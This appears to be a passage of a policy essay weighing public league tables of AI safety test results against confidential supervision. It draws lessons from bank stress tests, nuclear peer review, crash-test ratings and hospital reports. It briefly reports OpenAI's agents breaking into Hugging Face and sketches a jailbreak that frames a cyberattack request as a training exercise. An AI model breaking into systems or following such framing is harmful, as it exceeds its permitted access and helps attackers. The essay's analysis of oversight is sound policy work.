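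Governments are promising customers for this purpose because they have reasons to care about harm to strangers. Taylor calls federal purchasing "the fastest lever available". He wants agencies to require evidence from CAISI's public tests for each AI system they buy, including what the testers checked, how they did it and how uncertain the results are. He cites as a precedent the programme for encryption products that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, has run since 1995, and credits it with building a market for trustworthy products.

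This would work only if officials were willing to turn down a cheaper or more capable model because of its safety results. It might not need a ranking, since agencies can already use the encryption programme to check whether a product meets a standard, and buy on that basis without knowing which product is best.

Large private customers might also respond to published results. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, names finance, health care and life sciences as three of the biggest buyers of AI. Executives told the Council they want assurance that AI is reliable and secure so they can satisfy their boards, regulators and clients. Nguyen wants Congress to authorise a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body with power to set and enforce rules, partly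 to narrow the gap between what developers know and what buyers and the public know. He doesn't call for publishing each company's scores. A big bank could probably demand test results privately as a condition of its contract, so publication would help smaller customers that can't do so most.

Insurers could charge less to cover businesses that use safer models. They would need scores that predict claims, but safety scores may not do so. A model's refusal rate, for example, may be only weakly related to how often its customers lose money. Insurers would also need loss records to compare with the scores. According to Wray, Stanford's index counted 362 documented AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Dividing those incidents by company, model and type of harm would leave insurers with little data in each category.

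In one of the models in Milgrom's article, good news about a firm's prospects always raises its share price. A safety score would count as such news only if investors expected it to affect profits, for instance through lost contracts, fines or lawsuits. If unsafe models sold as well as safe ones and cost their developers nothing in court, investors could rationally ignore the scores.

According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic already face pressure from employees who reportedly worry that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. These employees can judge their own company from the inside, but they usually can't see how it compares with its competitors. A published comparison could strengthen an internal argument for more safety work, or help a researcher decide where to go next. This would put pressure on a developer only if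 its staff trusted the scores and losing the employees who care about them would hurt the company.

Publishing named comparisons can also put pressure on companies to match their rivals. When the Future of Life Institute compiled its 2025 grades, OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies that had published its full whistleblowing policy. It had done so only after press reports revealed that the policy severely restricted what staff could say against the company. The institute then advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish theirs, as OpenAI had.

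Cotra sees a more cooperative benefit in letting companies copy each other's safety methods. She writes that competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share these methods in private, so they learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish. But to copy a method, they would need much more than a score. If Pine learned that Oak had resisted 95% of jailbreaks, it would know that better protection was possible but not how to build it. Cotra wants companies to publish enough detail for others to reproduce a method and test whether it works on their own models.

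### Checking the tester

Publication would also let outsiders judge how well the government tests. Nguyen complains that the White House has disclosed so little about its voluntary testing process that Congress, allied governments, the public and the developers struggle to tell how useful, rigorous or fair it is. Protect Democracy is suing to see the rules. A government that tests in secret could set too low a standard, miss a serious flaw or go easy on a favoured company, and outsiders would have little chance of noticing.

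Private testers have their own conflicts of interest. Nguyen points out that AI companies have often paid the organisations that review them, and have lured away those organisations' staff with better pay. An industry-run tester might have even worse conflicts. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are discussing a body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American brokers. Taylor objects that this would put the measurement "inside the institutions being measured".

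Cotra proposes that evaluators explain what evidence they relied on and how they analysed it. Other scientists could then tell which evaluators are competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Her example is an investigation by METR, a non-profit evaluator where she works, into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as she could.

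A league table with one number for each company would be a poor way to achieve this, because readers could check almost nothing. They would need the methods, the margins of error and preferably some of the raw results. A regulator could publish all of that without naming anyone, but names would also let outsiders compare its result for a particular model with their own tests, or with what happened after the model's release. If a model with excellent marks then caused a serious incident, people could ask the regulator what it had missed.

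Publishing results might also change who gets a say in safety standards. Cotra argues that scientists outside AI companies struggle to contribute because they know so much less than those inside. The outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have less to gain from faster development, so she expects them to strike a different balance between safety and speed. Voters and legislators could use the results too, if the regulator explained what each one meant.

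## The case for keeping results between regulator and developer

A regulator can act on a test result without publishing it. Suppose it finds that a developer's new model will help with a cyberattack whenever the user calls the request a training exercise. The regulator could publish the model's poor score and hope that customers leave, or it could tell the developer about the fault and forbid the release until the developer fixes it. Supporters of confidential supervision prefer the second approach. They want a tester that sees everything, tells the developer what it finds, can demand changes and publishes little.

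Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, describes supervision as access to inside information and discretion to act on it. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview staff, and delay or change a release. Companies would want much of this material to stay private, though Wills doesn't argue for keeping results secret. Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), both Wharton professors, proposed supervising the leading AI companies the way the government supervises banks. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a blog post attacking the proposal, quotes its argument that banks tell supervisors things they "could never safely disclose publicly".

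Supervisors could also examine models that customers never see. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that the most serious future risks are likely to arise during development, when a company uses its most advanced models for its own research. A table comparing products on sale would not show these risks. By the essay's count, only three to six American companies are at the frontier, so a regulator could afford a permanent team for each. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight most important bank groups.

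Officials can sometimes warn the people who need to act without telling the public. According to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, the US Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair privately briefed the heads of five major banks about Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic had declined to release the model publicly because it was so good at finding unknown software flaws. The banks could act on the warning by checking their own systems, which their customers could not have done.

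### When rewarding a score makes a product less safe

Paul Milgrom's 1981 work on disclosure supports publication, but he later helped develop one of the best arguments against it. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why employers so often pay fixed wages when they could reward measured results. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would focus on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

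An AI developer could face the same choice. Suppose Oak puts 100 units of effort into safety. Half goes to training its model to refuse harmful requests, which the regulator tests. The other half goes to protecting the model's weights from theft and monitoring how staff use unreleased models, which the regulator doesn't test. Each unit of tested work adds one point of safety, and each unit of untested work adds two. The regulator then starts publishing refusal scores, customers favor developers with high scores, and Oak moves 30 units from untested work to tested work.

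| | Tested work | Untested work | Safety points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| After, with the same budget | 80 | 20 | 120 |
| After, with 30 extra units | 110 | 20 | 150 |
| After, with 50 extra units | 130 | 20 | 170 |

With the same budget, Oak's published score rises while its safety falls by a fifth. If publication also persuades Oak to spend more on safety, the first 30 extra units only restore its original level of safety, and any spending beyond that improves it.

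More generally, suppose a unit of tested work is worth *a*, a unit of untested work is worth *b*, and Oak gives up *d* units of untested work for each unit of tested work it adds. Safety falls when *d* × *b* is greater than *a*. In this example, *a* is 1 and *b* is 2. With a fixed budget, *d* is 1, so *d* × *b* is 2 and safety falls. With 50 extra units, Oak adds 80 units of tested work and gives up 30 units of untested work, so *d* is 0.375, *d* × *b* is 0.75, and safety rises.

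Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward uses the same comparison. When an employer can measure only one of two tasks, the best reward for the measured task is *a* − *d* × *b*, divided by a number that grows with the noise in the measurement and the worker's dislike of risk. If the two tasks help each other, *d* is negative and the reward should be higher. For example, a team that Oak hires to look for jailbreaks might also find holes in its internal monitoring. But if *d* × *b* exceeds *a*, the employer should discourage the measured work.

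They also prove that the best reward can be zero. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not how much care the builder takes. For a fixed fee, the builder will do a certain amount of work and divide it between speed and care as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner offers any bonus for speed, the builder loses money by spending time on care and so puts all the effort into speed. If a house built without care is worthless, the homeowner should offer no bonus.

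The argument is serious, but it assumes that Oak was already doing valuable untested work for its own reasons. A developer that neglects such work has little to give up, so publishing results can hardly make it worse. A regulator could also test more of what matters, though it would struggle to score things like how well a company listens to worried employees.

Private testing can distort effort too. If Oak needs a supervisor's permission to release a model, it has good reason to focus on whatever the supervisor checks. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* answers that supervisors can demand any information they think relevant, which makes their checks harder to prepare for. A public table is easier to prepare for, because a fair comparison requires the same questions for every developer and readers need to know roughly what those questions were. Supervisors can also set rules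 for work that is hard to score, as Holmstrom and Milgrom note employers often do when they can't assess performance well. For example, a supervisor could require Oak to guard its weights without grading how well it does so.

### What bank regulators keep secret and what they publish

American bank regulators keep their routine ratings secret but publish stress tests, which estimate how each large bank would cope with a severe recession.

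Examiners give each bank a routine rating from 1 to 5, called CAMELS after the things it covers, such as capital adequacy, asset quality and management. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Should regulators reveal information about banks?* (2014), only the bank's top management sees the rating. One reason for the secrecy is that publishing the results of routine examinations could make it harder for supervisors to collect information, as *The costs and benefits of bank supervisory disclosure* warns. AI testers that depend on developers' consent have even more reason to worry about losing access.

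Some evidence suggests that confidential bank supervision works. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), slides from a conference run with a bank lobby group, summarises research finding that supervisors typically identify troubled banks before they fail. Examinations make banks recognise losses sooner, and early intervention lowers the cost of closing a failed bank, although it also tightens credit.

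In 2009, however, investors didn't know how large the banks' losses would be, and private reassurance wasn't enough. The Federal Reserve tested the largest banks, gave them the results privately on 24 April, and planned to publish about ten days later. Hennessey (2009) supported publication in *Should bank stress test results be public?*, though he saw a small risk of panic. The Federal Reserve then released projected losses and capital shortfalls for each bank by name. Dogra and Rhee (2017) write that several researchers credit the exercise with restoring confidence in the financial system.

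Congress later required the tests by law. *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) describes the 2013 round, in which the Federal Reserve tested 18 banks against the same hypothetical recession, with unemployment rising to 12%, share prices falling by more than half and house prices falling by more than a fifth. The Federal Reserve published four measures of each bank's remaining capital, along with its projected losses on mortgages, credit cards and other loans. Regulators therefore also publish comparative results in banking, the industry that supporters of confidential supervision often cite.

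In *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*, Goldstein and Leitner (2013) summarise studies showing that bank stress tests gave markets new information and moved prices. They caution that this doesn't settle whether publishing the results did more good than harm. In 2009, for example, the US government also promised capital to banks that couldn't raise it privately, and the results may have reassured investors mainly by making that promise credible. Europe's 2010 tests did little for confidence because, as Goldstein and Sapra report, many people didn't find them credible.

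Goldstein and Sapra favour publication overall but describe four drawbacks, one of which is that it can stop banks from sharing risks. Goldstein and Leitner's model shows how. Suppose three banks have assets worth 1.4, 1.2 and 0.7, a bank with less than 1 gets into trouble, and only the regulator knows which bank is which. The average is 1.1, so a buyer will pay any of them 1.1 for its assets, and all three can sell and be safe. If the regulator publishes the values, nobody will pay more than 0.7 for the weakest bank's assets.

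In a crisis, withholding all results no longer works. If three banks' assets are worth 1.2, 0.8 and 0.7, their average is 0.9 and no buyer will pay 1. The regulator does best to give the first two banks the same good grade and only the third a bad one. The first two banks' assets average exactly 1, so both can safely sell at that price. If banks know their own strength, the strongest will refuse to sell at an average price, so the regulator has to reveal more. In some versions of the model, it should reveal everything.

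Publication can also cause a run, in which depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to do so. People in this position give public news more weight than it deserves because they know everyone else has heard it too. If a creditor's private information is exactly as reliable as the published result, the creditor should give the two equal weight. But in a model that Goldstein and Sapra describe, a creditor who cares equally about being right and about matching others gives the private information only a third of the total weight.

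Bank runs can happen quickly. On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to technology companies, announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and said it was trying to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, according to *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026).

The third cost is that banks may choose business that helps them pass the test but weakens them in the long run. Goldstein and Sapra cite a laboratory experiment in which experienced financial managers became more short-sighted when they had to report more often under pressure from share prices. Goldstein and Sapra also worry that banks will copy the regulator's model of risk instead of building their own, so that all of them miss the same danger. The fourth cost is that investors may do less research, which would make share prices less useful to regulators as a warning.

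AI developers don't insure one another the way banks do. A depositor who leaves a bank can help bring it down, but a customer who leaves Willow doesn't make its model more dangerous for those who stay. Regulators are also unlikely to learn much about a model's safety from its developer's share price. The third cost, which is Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument again, still applies, as does the risk that companies will be less frank. Goldstein and Sapra mostly set aside the complaint that disclosure helps competitors, because one firm's loss is another's gain. Publishing AI results may also help criminals, a danger their banking analysis doesn't cover.

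Even when results stay confidential, a regulator may have to be lenient to get honest answers. *Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (2015) finds this in a model of bank examinations. In the model, a regulator that publishes avoids this leniency, but spends more on monitoring and demands too much capital. Publishing is the better choice there when the regulator's own measurements are relatively inaccurate. This counts against the argument that AI results should stay private because the tests are immature, although a model built on bank debt and capital may not apply to AI.

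### Grades that only other chief executives see

The nuclear power industry has a private system that still uses comparison. American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes it as self-regulation through peer review. The companies gave INPO authority to press individual members to change because they recognised that one company's actions could affect them all.

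Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how this works at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO inspects plants, grades them in confidence, and shows the grades to the companies' chief executives when they meet. The public doesn't see the grades, but a poor one embarrasses a chief executive in front of peers who know how the plant compares with theirs, and it raises what the company pays for insurance.

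For AI, this would mean showing Oak, Pine and Willow one another's results without showing them to anyone else. The chief executives would understand the scores better than most newspaper readers, and Willow's chief executive would know that Oak had managed to do better. An industry body that wrote and enforced rules under government supervision could run such a system. Lawfare has published a proposal for such a body, though the proposal's own model is the body that oversees American brokers.

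One obvious weakness of the comparison is that Oak and Willow compete for the same customers. When INPO began, most American electricity companies had local monopolies, so they could learn of another company's bad grade without being able to take its customers. Oak's sales staff would be tempted to hint at Willow's score, and Willow would be aware of that temptation.

INPO's record is encouraging but hard to interpret. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, reports steady improvement over 20 years in worker safety, public safety and reliability. It credits INPO, the companies' own safety culture and a strong, independent government regulator. In ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's own representative gives the companies most of the credit. Neither source separates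 the effect of confidential grades from that of a public regulator with legal power over the plants. INPO's record is therefore good evidence that private comparison can work alongside such a regulator, but weak evidence that it could replace one.

### Who notices when a supervisor fails

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had plenty of warning before it collapsed, but they failed to respond quickly or firmly. Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, reports that the bank had quadrupled in size in a few years and that 94% of its deposits were uninsured. It left the post of chief risk officer vacant for most of the year before the collapse. When its own models gave worrying results, it changed the models' assumptions instead of its behaviour. A former senior supervisor told Tarullo that everything had gone wrong.

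The public found out only after the bank had failed. The Federal Reserve then released many of its confidential letters and ratings. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervised two other large banks that failed that spring, did not do the same. Tarullo argues that supervision is prone to failures like these even under leaders who believe in it, partly because outsiders and even agency heads find it hard to monitor.

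He also defends supervisors by noting that the public hears about the banks that fail but not about those that supervisors quietly save. He writes that studies of larger samples of banks, taken together, suggest that supervision has made the system safer. But most of those studies come from researchers affiliated with the banking agencies, because few others can see the ratings.

Secrecy is a greater concern if supervisors face pressure to be lenient. Tarullo thinks bank supervisors mostly do, because households and businesses want credit now and worry about a crisis later. In 2006, members of Congress from both parties attacked a proposal to restrain risky lending on commercial property. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many of them with heavy losses on such loans. AI supervisors could face similar complaints if they delayed a popular model. Published results would at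 least give critics of a lenient supervisor evidence to cite. Goldstein and Sapra similarly argue that a commitment to publish stress test results eases fears that regulators are privately going easy on a weak bank.

Supervisors may also become too close to the companies they oversee. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* describes this as the one major problem that supervision tends to make worse, since officials with wide discretion may come to share the companies' views or hope for better-paid jobs with them. Secrecy would make favouritism harder to spot. Lawfare reports that the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 after its release, and that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Outsiders would struggle to judge whether the two companies were treated equally, and the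 classified American testing system creates the same difficulty.

Confidential files can leak, too. *Experts Everywhere* argues that the US government is bad at keeping out Chinese spies and that officials sometimes leak information about companies they dislike. Wills accepts that access to company secrets could make supervisors a target for hackers. A supervisor that knows everything about every leading developer would hold more valuable secrets than one that tests finished products and publishes the scores.

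Above all, private supervision needs a supervisor that can require changes. Bank regulators can fine a bank that ignores its examiners, order it to stop unsafe practices, and remove its managers. AISI has no comparable powers, so it couldn't delay GPT-5.5's release until it had checked the final safeguards. The European Union's AI Office is much closer to the bank model because it can fine developers. Publishing its findings may be the strongest pressure an institute in AISI's position can apply.

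## Did crash-test ratings make cars safer?

Crash-test ratings are probably the best-known attempt to make a product safer by publishing scores for named companies. Carmakers redesigned their cars in response, and people in better-rated cars are less likely to die in the kinds of crash the tests imitate. The number of lives the ratings saved is much harder to estimate, because safety laws tightened and engineering improved during the same years.

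### How the ratings began

In the late 1970s, American safety standards used a 30 mph crash test. Joan Claybrook, who ran the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), assumed that carmakers tested their cars at 4 or 5 mph above that. In a 2019 speech published by the Australian road-safety group NRSPP, she recalled the president of General Motors admitting that the company tested at only 31 mph. Claybrook couldn't raise the legal standard, because a ten-year fight over airbags had only just ended. So in 1979 NHTSA began crashing cars at 35 mph, which involves 36% more energy than a 30 mph crash, and publishing the results by make and model. This became the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP).

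Japanese small cars did worse than American ones. Claybrook warned the Japanese manufacturers before she published the results, and they had statements ready about how they were improving the cars. Leaders of the American industry complained in person to her boss, the Secretary of Transportation. But when she offered viewers of a television show a free booklet of the results, 450,000 asked for a copy.

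The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by car insurers, began its own ratings in 1995. It drove cars into a crushable barrier at 40 mph, hitting it with only the driver's side of the front, and rated them good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

Governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups set up Euro NCAP, which published its first results, for seven small cars, on 4 February 1997. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* lists the scores: the Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three stars out of four, four other cars got two, and the Rover 100 got one. Sales of the Rover collapsed and the company withdrew it six months later, according to Evo, while all the two-star cars stayed on the market. The Rover was an old design, derived from the Austin Metro of 1980, so the company might have withdrawn it soon anyway.

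Carmakers attacked the tests, saying that no car could get four stars and that they would have to build cars like battering rams to pass, according to The AA, a British motoring organisation. Five months later the Volvo S40 got four stars, the only one of 13 family cars in that round to do it. This disproved the claim that no car could, but it didn't show that the ratings had made the S40 safer, because nobody can design a car in five months. Better evidence of the ratings' influence came in 1998, when Hobbs and McDonough reported in *Development of the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP)* that many carmakers had privately made four stars a requirement for new designs. The Renault Laguna became the first five-star car in 2001.

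### Do people in better-rated cars survive more crashes?

Injury rates alone can't show whether higher-rated cars are safer, since some drivers crash at higher speeds than others. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks*, accounted for this by studying two-car collisions and using the other car to gauge how severe the crash was. They used Swedish police reports from 1994 to early 2000. For each star rating, they divided the number of crashes that killed or severely injured the rated car's driver by the number that killed or severely injured the other driver.

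| Euro NCAP stars | Rated car's driver killed or badly hurt | Other driver killed or badly hurt | Ratio | Ratio after removing the effect of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not rated | 754 | 816 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Two | 135 | 146 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Three | 127 | 208 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Four | 31 | 48 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Lie and Tingvall concluded that three- and four-star cars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating. Part of the difference came from weight, since three-star cars were on average 190 kg heavier than two-star cars. After full correction for weight, three-star cars were 16% safer and four-star cars 21% safer than two-star cars. The four-star figures come from only 59 crashes. The researchers found no clear benefit for minor injuries.

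They also warned that the result did not prove that the ratings could predict the safety of an individual model. A company's concern for safety may explain why its cars do well both in the tests and on the road, and a car designed purely for the tests might not do well on the road.

Later police and insurance records, which include five-star cars, show the same pattern. The risk of any injury was 10% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, and the risk of death was 68% lower, plus or minus 32 points.

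American results also depend on how closely a real crash resembles the test. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005) found that in head-on crashes between similar vehicles, the odds of dying were about 74% lower for the driver of a good-rated vehicle than for the driver of a poor-rated one, with a confidence interval (the range of values consistent with the data) of 28% to 91%. When Farmer included all crashes between two such vehicles, the difference fell to 34%, which could be due to chance. *Do laboratory frontal crash test programs predict driver fatality risk* (Harless and Hoffer) reports that earlier studies of crashes very like the laboratory test mostly found that scores predicted deaths, while studies of other crashes found little or no relationship. Its own analysis found that scores predicted deaths for passenger cars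 but not for trucks.

The scores were also better at identifying the least safe cars than at ranking the rest. *Reliability and Validity of DOT Crash Tests* (1995), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, divided cars into fifths by their NCAP results. The worst fifth had significantly higher death rates than the rest, but the other four-fifths had similar rates. Chance also affected the scores, because NHTSA usually crashed only one car of each model. When GAO compared NHTSA's results with carmakers' own versions of the same test, only about half of the cars would have kept the same number of stars, and 8% would have changed by two stars or more.

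Careful drivers may also choose cars with better ratings, which would make those cars look safer than they are. The two-car method should help, but *Are Coarse Ratings Fine* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020) found evidence that it doesn't remove the problem. For instance, the faster car in a collision can suffer a worse second impact, and a well-designed crumple zone can protect people in both cars. The 30% and 74% figures are therefore probably better evidence that the tests measure something real than exact estimates of their effect.

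### Buyers and carmakers

When NBC's *Dateline* programme broadcast IIHS crash tests, neither market shares nor share prices moved. Supporters of market discipline would expect good results to raise a carmaker's sales and share price.

Some later ratings did affect sales. In August 2012, the Volvo S60 was one of only two cars to earn a good rating in a new IIHS test, and dealers reported selling 41% more S60s the following week than the week before. A week of dealers' reports is weak evidence, but Duong and Scott (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race*. The IIHS changes the requirements for its "Top Safety Pick" award most years, so two cars with the same test results can differ in whether they win it. Duong and Scott used these changes and new-car registrations in Texas from 2014 to 2019 to estimate that the award raised demand for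 a model by about 11%, which would lift a typical model's market share from 0.6% to 0.66%. Some of the increase probably comes from advertising, since carmakers and dealers promote the award.

Buyers might respond more to finer ratings. The IIHS and NHTSA turn detailed measurements into a few grades or stars. Liu and colleagues simulated what would happen if buyers saw an exact safety score instead. In their model, buyers switched cars enough to reduce American road deaths by 7.4%, or about 1,850 a year. They did not account for the possibility that buyers would find an exact score harder to use. GAO's repeat tests suggest that an exact score could also look more precise than the test behind it.

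Carmakers seem to have reacted more quickly than buyers. The Japanese companies started work before NHTSA had published anything. Hobbs and McDonough wrote that European carmakers immediately tried to improve existing models, and in many cases made optional safety equipment standard across the European Union. A company designs a car years before selling it, so it has to act on how it expects buyers to react. A bad result can also count against a model for as long as it is sold. The *Dateline* evidence is therefore consistent with market discipline, though it suggests that fear of losing customers mattered more than actually losing them.

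### How much was due to regulation?

New European crash laws came in at almost the same time as Euro NCAP. New designs had to pass front and side crash tests from October 1998, and existing designs had until October 2003, according to Hansard (1998), the record of the British parliament. Euro NCAP based its tests on the same procedures but made the front crash faster, so a carmaker that prepared for the law was also preparing for the ratings.

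Global NCAP, which supports rating programmes around the world, has published claims that both ratings and legal standards saved lives. In its anniversary statement, it credited Euro NCAP with helping to save more than 78,000 lives. In *Crashing Cars To Save Lives*, its secretary general, Ward, credited the legal standards with halving deaths among people in cars. Both figures must include many of the same survivors. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, says the exact effect of Euro NCAP is difficult to determine.

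In tests by NCAP, the American programme, the average chance of a serious injury fell from more than 50% in 1980 to less than 20% in 1993. GAO thought carmakers' efforts to score well had contributed to safety on the road, but it also couldn't say by how much. It noted that airbags explained a significant part of the improvement in scores.

Ratings may deserve some of the credit for safer cars, because a legal minimum gives a company no reason to exceed it. Euro NCAP repeatedly made its top rating harder to earn, and carmakers continued to earn it.

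This pressure was weak for pedestrian protection. The people who benefit from a softer bonnet aren't the ones buying the car, and for years carmakers did little about it. The European Commission reported that only one car had reached four stars for pedestrian protection and fewer than 7% had reached three. It expected improvement only when new legislation took effect. Van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues (2016) write in *The European New Car Assessment Programme* that innovations such as bonnets that pop up to cushion a pedestrian remained uncommon until 2009. That year Euro NCAP combined its separate ratings into one, so a car could no longer get five stars while doing badly on pedestrians, and the European Union adopted a new pedestrian safety law. Because the two changes came together, it's hard to tell which mattered more.

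More accurate information for buyers could sometimes make other people less safe. Heavier cars protect their occupants better but are more dangerous to everyone they hit. The IIHS and NHTSA leave weight out of their ratings, and Duong and Scott estimate that including it would push buyers towards heavier cars. As the average car got heavier, later buyers would want even heavier ones.

### The side that nobody tested

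By the 2000s most cars were getting top marks in NHTSA's frontal test, in which the car's whole width hits a wall. But Canadian Underwriter's *Full Frontal Crashes* reported that when the IIHS studied serious frontal crashes on the road, only 6% of the occupants had been in crashes like that. Another 24% of the cases were like the IIHS's own test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier.

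In 2012 the IIHS added a small-overlap test, in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits the barrier. It roughly simulates a car clipping a tree or the corner of an oncoming vehicle. The main beams that absorb crash energy usually lie further in, so many cars that did well in the older tests did badly in this one. Carmakers responded by strengthening their designs.

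In 2016 the IIHS ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs, all of which had good ratings on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating, and the Toyota RAV4 would have been rated poor. Some carmakers had strengthened only the side that the IIHS tested.

Reinforcing only the tested side of a car is gaming, and it illustrates the worry that companies will improve what a regulator measures and neglect the rest. It is also some of the best evidence that ratings change designs. American law required no small-overlap test, and general progress in engineering would have strengthened both sides, so it's hard to explain reinforcing only one except as a response to the rating.

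The reinforcement seems to have helped drivers. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* compared deaths in frontal crashes, adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. Drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11% for acceptable-rated vehicles and 5% for marginal ones, though the 5% could be chance. The 2016 tests showed that front passengers had missed out on an improvement, but not that they had become less safe.

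The IIHS responded by rating passenger-side protection as well, starting in 2017, five years after it introduced the test for the driver's side. It then required a decent passenger-side result for its awards.

Euro NCAP found similar behaviour inside the car. Its dummies' knees always hit the same small areas of the dashboard, so carmakers kept those areas clear of hazards. Real people hit their knees on other parts, including hard structures around the steering column. Euro NCAP therefore had its inspectors examine the whole area and take off points for hazards the dummy had missed. Hobbs and McDonough also worried that parts that pushed on a dummy's pelvis in a side impact could reduce the load on its chest in a way that might not work for a person.

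High scores eventually became so common that they gave buyers little information. By 2007 so many cars had five stars for protecting adults that the media were losing interest, which was one reason Euro NCAP overhauled its ratings in 2009. It now updates its requirements every three years. NHTSA moved more slowly, and the Consumer Federation of America complained of "starflation" in *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program* (2019).

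### What carries over to AI

Euro NCAP can test a car without the carmaker's permission by buying one anonymously from a dealer, as its *Car safety testing* explains, and it crashes the same structure that customers get. A closed AI model stays on the developer's computers, so the developer could change the model or its filters the day after the test, or treat an account differently if it recognised the tester. Open-weight models are more like cars, because a tester can download a copy and keep it. For closed models, a regulator could use anonymous accounts and repeat its tests regularly, but it could only test the models with their safeguards switched on.

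Regulators could more easily copy how Euro NCAP treated carmakers. In the early programme, a carmaker could watch the test, see all the data and object before publication. If they couldn't resolve a problem, Euro NCAP could repeat the test, but the new result replaced the old one whether or not the carmaker liked it. AI developers would have fewer grounds to call a comparison unfair if they had the same rights.

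Crash tests also have the advantage that the physics of a collision doesn't change, whereas people who attack AI models share what works and try new methods. A model that resisted every jailbreak in March could fail against a new one in April, even if its developer had changed nothing. Three years between updates would therefore be far too long for a test of AI safeguards.

Car ratings can also be checked against real crashes, because police forces count the dead and injured and record what they were driving. Lie and Tingvall could check a programme about three years old against 1,779 crashes with a severe or fatal injury. Nobody has similar records for AI, where incident counts are still too sparse to compare models. A regulator could publish safety scores for years without learning whether higher-scoring models did less harm. It could start to fix this by requiring developers to report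 serious incidents for each model and by recording how much people used each one, since a popular model can have more incidents even if it is safer.

Car buyers also have a personal reason to care about most of what the ratings measure, because it protects them and their families. AI safeguards against helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons mostly protect strangers, as a soft bonnet protects pedestrians. For these risks, the slow progress on pedestrian protection is probably a better guide to what published scores would achieve than the rapid spread of four-star cars.

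Finally, a criminal could use a table of AI models' refusal rates to choose which model to try first. Crash ratings don't carry this risk, because knowing that the Rover 100 earned one star doesn't help anyone cause a crash or hurt its driver.

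## Did hospital league tables improve care?

Published hospital ratings seem to have improved care in some places and harmed the sickest patients in others. Researchers in Wisconsin also compared publishing hospitals' results with sending them to the hospitals privately, a comparison that crash tests can't provide.

### Public and private reports in Wisconsin

The Alliance is a group of employers around Madison, Wisconsin, that buys health care for its members' staff. In autumn 2001 it published *QualityCounts*, a report that rated deaths and complications at 24 hospitals as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected. The ratings covered surgery and non-surgical care overall, and hip and knee operations, heart care and childbirth specifically. The Alliance listed the hospitals in order of performance, inserted the report in the Madison newspaper and had employers send it to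 their employees' homes.

In *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003) used the launch of the public report as an experiment. They randomly split the state's 98 general hospitals that were not in the report into two groups. Hospitals in one group each received a private report on their own results, and those in the other received nothing. They dropped seven hospitals with inadequate data, leaving 115 in the study. The hospitals in the public report weren't randomly chosen, but the three groups were similar in size and earlier performance.

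The researchers surveyed the hospitals about nine months later. For *Hospital Performance Reports* (2005), they checked the results again two years after publication.

| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement activities in childbirth, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Improvement activities in heart care, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Low scorers in childbirth working to reduce haemorrhage | 88% | 27% | 9% |
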